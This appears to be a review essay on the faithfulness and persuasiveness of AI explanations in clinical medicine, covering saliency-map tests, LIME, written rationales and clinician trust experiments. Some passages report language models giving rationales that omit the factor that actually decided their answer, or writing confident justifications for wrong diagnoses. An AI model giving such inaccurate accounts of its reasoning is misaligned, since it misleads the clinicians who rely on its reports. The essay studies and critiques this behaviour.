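A map can be faithful and still too vague to use. Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that explanations can fail in ways that matter for decisions about individual patients. *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such failure with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A map might highlight the T wave, the bump that appears as the heart muscle recovers after each beat. The model could have responded to the wave's height, shape or timing, and a cardiologist would interpret each differently.

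Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explainability from 0 to 5, on which such maps reach only level 1. A level 2 system would show how a change to the ECG, such as a shorter interval between two waves, changes the prediction. Researchers have begun to build programs that generate altered ECGs for this purpose. The explanations are only as good as these programs, though, and Arends and colleagues did not test any of them.

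Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, and if a map highlights a kidney, nobody can be sure the model responded to the kidney. Entries in a health record, however, have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that a patient's glucose and body mass index drove a prediction may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

They accept the objection for images, acknowledge that post hoc explanations can be unfaithful, and recommend a simple, transparent model whenever possible. A clear label does not make an explanation faithful, since a method can select glucose when the model relied mostly on something else. But explanations are easier to check with records, because a doctor can change the glucose value, run the model again and see how the prediction changes. Babic and colleagues favour this kind of interaction, which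 uses the black box itself without a second algorithm.

### Randomizing the model

Nobody has a readable account of what a black-box model did, so researchers cannot check an explanation against one. They use indirect tests instead, such as destroying what the model has learned and seeing whether its saliency map changes.

1. The researchers make a map for the trained model.
2. They replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, usually starting at the output.
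3. After each step, they make a new map and measure its correlation with the original.

If a saliency map stays much the same when the model's learned weights are randomized, it cannot reflect what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 and found that some methods produced reassuring maps even for untrained models. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied it to medical images. They also checked whether the maps located abnormalities and whether the results were repeatable and reproducible. Each of the eight methods failed at least one of the four tests.

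Arends and colleagues ran a much larger study in 2026. They trained and tested 90 networks for nine diagnoses on 873,710 ECGs, and the average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then compared 12 explanation methods. For the randomization test, they used one network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. With most methods, the correlation with the original map fell to nearly zero. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation still produced maps that partly resembled the originals after every layer was random.

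A map can also be insensitive to changes in the part of the network closest to the decision. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports that randomizing only a model's last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet maps from a method called LeGrad hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93. The study also notes that a map can pass this test by changing with the weights, which shows that it depends on the trained model in some way, but it may not mark a lesion or the features that mattered most.

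### Perturbing the input

Another test alters the patient's data instead of the model. If a map marks what the model relies on, destroying the marked parts should make the predictions much worse. Arends and colleagues took the 1% of each ECG that a method ranked highest and replaced it with noisy values based on the neighbouring points. They repeated this until they had altered 30% of the recording.

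| Method | Map after full randomization | AUROC after altering 30% of the ECG |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Still partly resembles the original | About 0.50 |
| Saliency | Still partly resembles the original | About 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP and Gradient*Input | Almost no resemblance | About 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | Almost no resemblance | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad did best in this test even though it had failed the randomization test, while Grad-CAM had the opposite results. This is possibly because SmoothGrad partly traces the prominent waves of the heartbeat. Destroying those waves would disable almost any ECG model, and the map would still show them after the model's weights were randomized. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore choose a poor method and be fairly confident in it.

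Researchers can also run the test in reverse, revealing the highest-ranked parts of an image and recording how quickly the prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays. The best method scored 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 from revealing parts at random. The researchers had found Grad-CAM's maps more focused and easier to explain, and a related measure had also favoured them, so they advised using the test cautiously. That caution may be justified, since a partly hidden X-ray is unlike anything the model saw in training. But if researchers trust a test of faithfulness only when it favours the maps that look right, they are still judging the maps by plausibility.

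In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts had trouble identifying the altered ones (less than 44.8% correct). The alterations reduced a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map. A radiologist who used the map to check the system would have seen no sign of the decline.

### Comparing maps with experts' markings

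Researchers often ask radiologists or pathologists to outline the disease, then measure how well the region a map highlights matches the outline. The usual score is the area that both cover, divided by the area that at least one covers. If the highlighted region and the outline each cover 100 pixels and share 68, they cover 132 pixels in total, and the score is 68/132, or about 0.52.

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) compared explanation methods on 2,847 small images of lymph nodes on which experts had marked cancer that had spread from the breast. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with the experts' marks, with an average score of 0.52, while SHAP reached 0.46 and Grad-CAM 0.38. Da Silva also measured faithfulness, by replacing the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averaging the fall in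 the predicted probability. SHAP scored highest on this measure, at 0.61, ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 0.57, and Grad-CAM was again last at 0.44. The method that agreed best with the experts was therefore not the most faithful, though the differences between the top two methods were small.

Comparing a map with an expert's outline tests whether the map is plausible. If a model relies on an eyeball instead of the lesion, a perfectly faithful map will score zero. A low score therefore does not show whether the map misrepresents the model or the model relies on the wrong thing. Some overlap also occurs by chance, so *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, which evaluated maps for 47 patients, compared the share of each map inside the lesion with the share of the image that the lesion covers.

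Da Silva argues that good overlap is also evidence about the model. More accurate networks had maps closer to the experts' markings, with a correlation of 0.81, which suggests that they had learned to recognise cancerous tissue. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because the correlation comes from only three networks. Da Silva also calculated the overlap only for images with cancer that the networks had classified correctly, so the result cannot show whether maps look less convincing when the prediction is wrong.

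### When methods disagree about the same case

A hospital that buys an AI system will probably see the output of one explanation method, and another method could explain the same prediction differently. Arends and colleagues found that correlations between maps from different families of methods were uniformly low, while correlations within one family ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Da Silva found more agreement on the lymph node images, especially between Grad-CAM++ and a version of LIME.

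Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different quantities. Some measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, while others divide the prediction among the inputs. Two versions of SHAP gave insulin 0 and 10 points for the same patient for the same reason. A doctor needs to know which quantity an explanation measures to use it properly, and a coloured map does not show that.

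Da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of three methods highlight. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining explanations to reduce the risk of misleading ones. Combining methods should remove some errors that only one method makes, but not those that methods share. For example, LIME and the usual versions of SHAP assign importance to suppressor variables.

The explanation maps also changed when Arends and colleagues retrained a network on the same ECGs from a different random starting point. For most methods, the average correlation between the old and new maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. Even for a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, it averaged 0.57. Each map could still be faithful to its own network, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. But a researcher looking for new signs of disease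 in such maps may find different ones after each training run.

### Highlighted words in clinical notes

Explanations of text models have their own problems, even though words have clearer meanings than pixels. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. They used LIME to rank the words that influenced each prediction.

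In 20 test cases, the researchers deleted the ten words LIME ranked highest, one at a time. Removing the first one or two usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, and much more than removing random words did. Deletions after the first three or four changed little. So LIME found words that mattered, but a doctor who read the whole list would give most of it too much weight.

Many of the highest-ranked items were underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and". When Miok and colleagues filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral" took their place. The researchers treat the uninformative items mainly as a weakness of the explanation method. But the original ranking could also be accurate, if the model relies on formatting and sentence structure. In that case, the filtered list would look more sensible to a doctor but describe the model less accurately.

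LIME also tests the model on text that no doctor would write. Miok and colleagues made up a short note about a woman with chest pain and generated 500 versions with words missing. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%), including some that were close to nonsense, a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. LIME fits its formula to predictions like these, so the explanation partly describes how the model handles broken sentences.

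### Written rationales

A rationale written by a language model connects the findings in an argument, so it avoids the problem of isolated words. But the argument can be medically sound even if the model reached the diagnosis some other way.

Researchers can test whether a rationale reports what the model did by changing a detail in the input that should not matter and checking whether the rationale mentions it. For example, they could add a line to a patient's notes saying that a senior colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung. If the diagnosis changes to a clot but the rationale cites only the patient's heart rate and oxygen level, the rationale has left out what changed the answer.

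Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 on general reasoning questions. They arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The language models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their rationales almost never mentioned the pattern. A fluent rationale can therefore omit a factor that decided the answer. The experiment used no medical cases and tested models that are now several generations old, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in diagnosis today.

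### The comparison with human experts

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations have the same limitation, yet doctors rely on them. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, doctors need functional understanding, such as the ability to predict a model's output. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations improved this ability. They also cite evidence that radiologists who used saliency maps made better decisions, though an explanation could improve decisions without being faithful to the model.

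They concede that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation and cannot by themselves justify its output. Their argument still requires explanations to be faithful to the model's behavior, though not to its internal steps, because an inaccurate account of that behavior can't help a doctor predict the model's output. The formula for A and B meets this standard fairly well, since it is never more than 2 points off, but a saliency map that stays the same while the predictions change does not.

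In one of their examples, a manager refuses to upgrade an organisation's technology and blames a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money is real and may be a good reason to refuse, but a colleague who raises the money will still get a refusal. Similarly, if a system's rationale cites a fever that played no part in its diagnosis of pneumonia, the doctor may expect the diagnosis to change once the fever turns out to be a recording error, but it will not.

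## Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a prediction is right

A system might explain that it diagnosed pneumonia because of a fever and a shadow on the scan. The doctor usually wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, not how the system works, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would not settle that. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that users who see a faithful explanation of a wrong answer will not necessarily reject the answer. According to the critics' third and fourth premises, clinicians judge an explanation largely by its plausibility, and plausibility is a poor sign that the prediction is right.

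### How readers come to trust an explanation

Researchers often treat plausibility as a strength in an explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing XAI, scores heat maps for plausibility. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated heat maps of brain tumours by how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgment. The researchers had asked them to use that standard, so the ratings do not show how neurosurgeons would judge a map on the ward. The neonatal doctor who liked a method because it fitted "my ground truth" is only one interviewee. Direct evidence for premise 3 is therefore limited, though some well-known habits of thought make the premise likely.

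Confirmation bias is the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a fever and a cough. The AI agrees, and its explanation lists the fever and the cough. The doctor now feels much surer, but has counted the same two findings twice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a better pattern in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one item of evidence and verify any disagreement. Here the doctor and the AI agree, so the doctor would also have to check what evidence the agreement is based on.

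The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one really does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. An intensive-care doctor who sees a SHAP chart with every kidney-injury alert may similarly feel familiar with the model, but be unable to say how much the estimated risk would fall if one blood test came back normal.

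*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found something close to this illusion among high-school graduates who judged answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard science and maths questions. Some participants saw the step-by-step text that R1 had produced before answering. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. In 83.0% of cases, participants said the other model's argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own text. But the argument was not a record of how R1 reached its answer, though R1's own text may not be a faithful record either.

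Both habits can lead to false security. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 60% of the time, whether or not it comes with a convincing list of reasons. A doctor who would be 60% confident in the alert alone, but is 80% confident after reading the list, has 20 percentage points of false security. This can happen even when the alert is right, and it becomes over-reliance only if the doctor follows a wrong one. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, warn of such unwarranted confidence in intensive care, and say that clinicians using explainable models seem less able to catch major errors. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Algorithm*, strongly support XAI in surgery, but stress that even a perfectly transparent model may be poorly validated and so not deserve trust.

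Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 volunteers to solve visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left confidence about the same. The explanation then raised confidence slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

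### How much confidence an explanation should add

A symptom supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it is more common in patients who have the disease than in those who do not, and doctors can judge an AI's explanation by the same rule. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites ST-segment elevation, a change in the heart's electrical trace, as a sign of a heart attack. The explanation sounds authoritative, but pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, can cause the same change, so an explanation that is equally convincing in both cases does not help a doctor tell them apart.

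Bayes' rule makes this exact. If R means that the AI's answer is right, W that it is wrong, and C that the explanation is convincing, then

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(W\mid C)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid W)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of right predictions that come with a convincing explanation divided by the share of wrong predictions that do. If the ratio is 1, a convincing explanation should not change the reader's confidence.

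Suppose an AI is right 73% of the time, and that 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. The table shows 2,000 answers.

| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1,387 | 73 | 1,460 |
| AI wrong | 486 | 54 | 540 |
| Share right | 74% | 57% | 73% |

The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a convincing explanation should raise confidence by only one percentage point, from 73% to 74%. An unconvincing one should lower it by about 16 points, because unconvincing explanations are twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones. But only 127 of the 2,000 answers would have an unconvincing explanation, and more than half of those answers would be right.

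The 95% and 90% are assumptions, but the general pattern is realistic for language models. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* reports that all but one of the models tested consistently gave a logical-sounding justification for the diagnosis they chose. The tests included questions the models got wrong, and some for which every option was wrong.

### An experiment with 257 medical students

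Khanna and colleagues measured how much explanations change people's minds. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in China and gave each of them 15 written cases, for 3,855 decisions in all. In each case, the students had to pick the right drug from a list of five. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the advice and was right about 73% of the time. The students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without help.

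In each case, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs by how likely each was to be right. They then predicted how much the advice would sharpen their estimates, saw the advice, and divided the points again. They earned more money for estimates closer to the truth. Half of the students saw explanations and half did not. Within each half, some saw a single recommended drug, while others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

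Khanna and colleagues defined accuracy as the final probability a student assigned to the right drug. Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall. The researchers conclude that systems should show explanations selectively.

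The effect depended heavily on what the students had thought before they saw the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Confirmation bias does not explain this pattern well. Explanations had their largest effects when the AI contradicted the student, and they made students more willing to give up their own answer. The experiment cannot rule out confirmation bias, because students who already agreed with the AI had little room to become more accurate. But the results support the idea that explanations persuade people more strongly than they support the idea that people accept only the explanations they expected.

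Showing probabilities made students more cautious, but it did not prevent the harm, and explanations undid much of that caution. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Still, when wrong advice was explained, students who saw probabilities gave 11.6% to the right drug, compared with 7.3% for the others.

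### How accurate the students took the AI to be

To measure trust, Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from each change of mind to the AI accuracy that would justify it under Bayes' rule. For example, a student who moves from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug is treating the AI as about 77% accurate. On average, students who saw explanations updated as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Comparing the odds with those for the true accuracy gives the likelihood ratios that would justify this much trust:

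$$\frac{0.882/0.118}{0.73/0.27}\approx 2.8 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.792/0.208}{0.73/0.27}\approx 1.4$$

The ratio would be about 2.8 if, say, 95% of right answers but only 34% of wrong ones came with convincing explanations, and about 1.4 if 68% of wrong ones did.

The explanations were not responsible for all of this trust, because students without them also overestimated the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
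|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy without explanations | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Implied accuracy with explanations | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| Likelihood ratio for the trust shown with explanations | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Part of that ratio added by explanations | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The instructions gave the AI's accuracy only as above 70%, so a student could reasonably have guessed 80%. The last row is therefore the fairer measure of the explanations' influence. Even those ratios are well above the 1.06 in the worked example, but whether they were too high depends on how much more convincing the explanations of right answers were than those of wrong answers.

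Students trusted the AI somewhat more when it was right, probably because they recognised some good and bad choices themselves. Explanations barely widened the gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice, which was 8.1 points without them and 9.0 points with them. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because they increased the size of belief changes more for wrong advice than for right advice. That measure is hard to interpret, since right advice more often matches a student's first choice, leaving less room for change.

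The clearest sign of false security is that when the advice was wrong, explanations made the students more certain while lowering the probability they assigned to the right drug. Their certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886 on a scale from 0.2, for equal points on all five drugs, to 1, for all the points on one drug.

The participants were students answering exam questions, who could not examine a patient or order further tests. Experienced doctors may be harder to persuade, though Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. GPT-4o is also an old model. Greater accuracy would make errors rarer, but it would not make a convincing explanation better evidence that a prediction is right. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a ratio of 1.06 justifies raising confidence only to about 95.3%.

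### When explanations of wrong answers look worse

Khanna and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's explanations were on average equally good for right and wrong answers, because the model had no information about which answers were right. They did not measure this, and it does not follow, because an explanation for a wrong diagnosis may have to omit a finding or include a false statement. For example, a patient with pericarditis may have ST-segment elevation, which also occurs in heart attacks, and a scratching sound over the heart, which a heart attack would not explain. If an explanation for a heart attack leaves out the sound, a doctor who knows about it can notice the omission.

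*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that experts notice such flaws. Two physicians read 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote for its diagnoses and looked for inaccuracies and false logic. They did not see the original questions or know which diagnoses were right. They found errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

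By these figures, 82% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones had a clean rationale, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, a clean rationale would raise confidence in an answer to about 86%, and a flawed one would lower it to about 43%. A clean rationale would therefore justify a large increase in trust, which seriously challenges premise 4.

It would not justify what the students did, however. A reader who applied these ratios would, on average, give right answers a 79% chance of being right and wrong answers a 58% chance. The students' figures were 88% and 79%. Explanations should have made them more suspicious of wrong advice, but the students became more trusting. Perhaps GPT-4o's explanations contained fewer visible errors, or perhaps the students did not look for them. The two physicians had been asked to find faults, unlike a clinician reading a rationale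 on a busy ward. The 65% is also imprecise, because only about 22 of the 100 rationales would have been for wrong answers, given that GPT-4 answered 78% of the full question set correctly with this type of prompt.

Another ECG study suggests that experts easily agree on obvious errors. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians independently rated the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for ECG images. They agreed on about nine in ten explanations and judged more than half completely incorrect. But the study does not compare the explanations for right and wrong diagnoses, so it gives no likelihood ratio.

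How much an explanation reveals also depends on the model that wrote it. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave two language models 40 rare cases, each in five versions, most of them with clues removed. Four medically trained raters scored the answers. Whether the diagnosis was right correlated only moderately with how well the answer was written (0.48) and more strongly with the depth of its justification (0.69). The raters scored both the diagnosis and the justification, so a wrong diagnosis may have lowered their scores for the rest of the answer.

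When HuatuoGPT, a specialised medical model, failed, its justifications often became visibly poor. The justifications from GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, never fell below the middle of the scale. With the most clues removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 95.0% to 32.5%, but its writing still scored 0.88 out of 1. A doctor could therefore learn to spot HuatuoGPT's errors from its explanations and then miss GPT-4o-mini's. Asking another AI to check would not have solved the problem, because four language models acting as judges approved between 48% and 100% of the answers that the human raters had failed, even though the judges had the correct diagnosis.

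An answer still needs checking even when its explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones.

Explanations seem to help most when readers can check the argument against the facts in front of them. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants answered verbal logic questions from a law-school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanation accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Those who saw only the answer accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone. The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference is plausible because a reader can test a verbal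 argument line by line. A rationale for a drug dose may be more like the logic questions, since a doctor can check it against the patient's weight and kidney function, while a rationale for a faint shadow on a scan may be more like the puzzles.

Other studies have found weaker signs of this ability. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessing claims reported using the AI's explanations somewhat more when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%), and one said that reading them sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice.

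An explanation can also make errors easier to find by including the case against the answer. Palod and colleagues tested this with 25 people in each group. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. With arguments for and against, participants accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. The study did not involve clinicians or medical questions. But in the heart example, a two-sided explanation might include the scratching sound, which a doctor could check for with a stethoscope.

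## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

In the drug-choice experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations made medical students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The critics' fifth premise extends this worry to practising clinicians. Researchers have now run experiments with radiologists, hospital doctors, sonographers, dermatologists and primary care physicians. These studies differ in who took part, what kind of explanation participants saw and how often the AI was wrong, which may explain why their results look contradictory.

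### What an experiment has to compare

If doctors who receive an AI's advice and an explanation do better than doctors working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the advice. An experiment on explanations therefore needs a condition in which doctors receive the advice without an explanation. It also needs to include cases in which the AI is wrong, because over-reliance cannot happen without them, and to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

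The hypothetical figures below show why the separate results matter. Doctors read 100 X-rays, and the AI is right about 80 of them.

| Correct decisions | AI right (80 X-rays) | AI wrong (20 X-rays) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| With an explanation that makes all advice more persuasive | 74 | 4 | 78 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 74 | 14 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation prevents six errors of under-reliance and causes six of over-reliance, so the total number of errors stays at 78. Researchers who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanation had no effect. XAI developers hope for the result in the last row, where doctors follow correct advice more often and catch more of the AI's mistakes.

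### Heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw predictions with explanations, 231 saw predictions alone, and all worked through nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

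Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction with heat map |
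|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the problem is that a clinician first has to understand what the map shows.

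This experiment only partly supports the critics who often cite it. The heat maps failed to protect clinicians from biased models, but that doesn't show the maps created false security, since clinicians who saw no maps followed those models at least as readily. The result also counts against premise 3. A map that marks bones to explain pneumonia is implausible, so clinicians who judged predictions by the plausibility of the explanation should have rejected many of the biased models' predictions.

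The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which heat maps also made little difference. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

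Hatherley and colleagues rely on a more favourable 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone. They were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as in the last row of the hypothetical table.

The task may explain the difference. A radiologist searching for a lesion wants to know where to look, and can check the marked spot for one. The clinicians in the respiratory experiment had to choose between diseases. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the lungs, so even a sensible map would often fit either diagnosis.

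### Clinicians who did worse with explanations

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, looked at how individual clinicians respond to explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanations combined heat maps with examples from the training images, showing which parts the model had matched to parts of the new image.

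The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. It fell further to 14.3 days when explanations were added, but this improvement was not statistically significant. With the explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, by as much as 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by as much as 4.6 days.

Some spread of this kind would occur even if explanations had no effect, and two of the four got worse by only 0.4 and 1.2 days. But one comment suggests a real cause. A clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so ignoring its estimates made the clinician less accurate.

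Nicolson and colleagues classified an estimate as over-reliance if the participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was less accurate than their own first estimate. Under-reliance meant failing to move towards a more accurate model estimate. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so the main danger here was that clinicians would disregard a good model.

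The experiment has limits besides its size. Everyone saw the explanations last, after practising the task twice, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age from measurements, and none of the participants had trained to judge it by eye.

### Written rationales

Written rationales seem more persuasive than heat maps. In 2024, Maxime Kayser and colleagues compared the two with 85 healthcare practitioners who used AI advice to read chest X-rays. Rationales alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The quality of the explanations also mattered, especially whether those for right advice contained more correct information than those for wrong advice. Bayes' rule would justify trusting a convincing explanation only if they did.

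The format of an explanation can also affect how much it helps. In an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with medical images. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than both those who saw only its diagnosis and those who saw a comparison of several possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning contains individual claims about the image, which a radiologist can check by looking at it.

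In 2026, Teng and colleagues found less favourable results in an experiment with 111 students, where misleading explanations did harm and correct ones did not help. In an earlier experiment on antidepressants, which Nicolson and colleagues cite, clinicians made worse treatment choices when they saw explanations of incorrect predictions.

### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

Another approach is to explain a diagnosis with the criteria specialists already use. For example, a system might name an irregular pattern of pigment and mark where it appears on the mole. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues built such a system to distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles.

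*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that its AI system's explanations closely matched those of dermatologists. Dermatologists trusted the system more and were more confident in their diagnoses than when they used conventional AI, but they were not significantly more accurate. Greater confidence without greater accuracy fits the critics' account of false security, although it could help doctors who were previously too hesitant.

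A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists made diagnoses with AI predictions alone and with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and of harmless moles they identified correctly) was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

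### Lay people judging moles

Two experiments on skin disease compared all these forms of help except the specialist criteria. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested lay people on moles and primary care physicians on a wider range of conditions. They collected the data in 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

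In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of them. Every participant saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale.

A image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a separate model from OpenAI, wrote the rationales. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's computation, so its rationales could not faithfully describe how the classifier reached its diagnoses.

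| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

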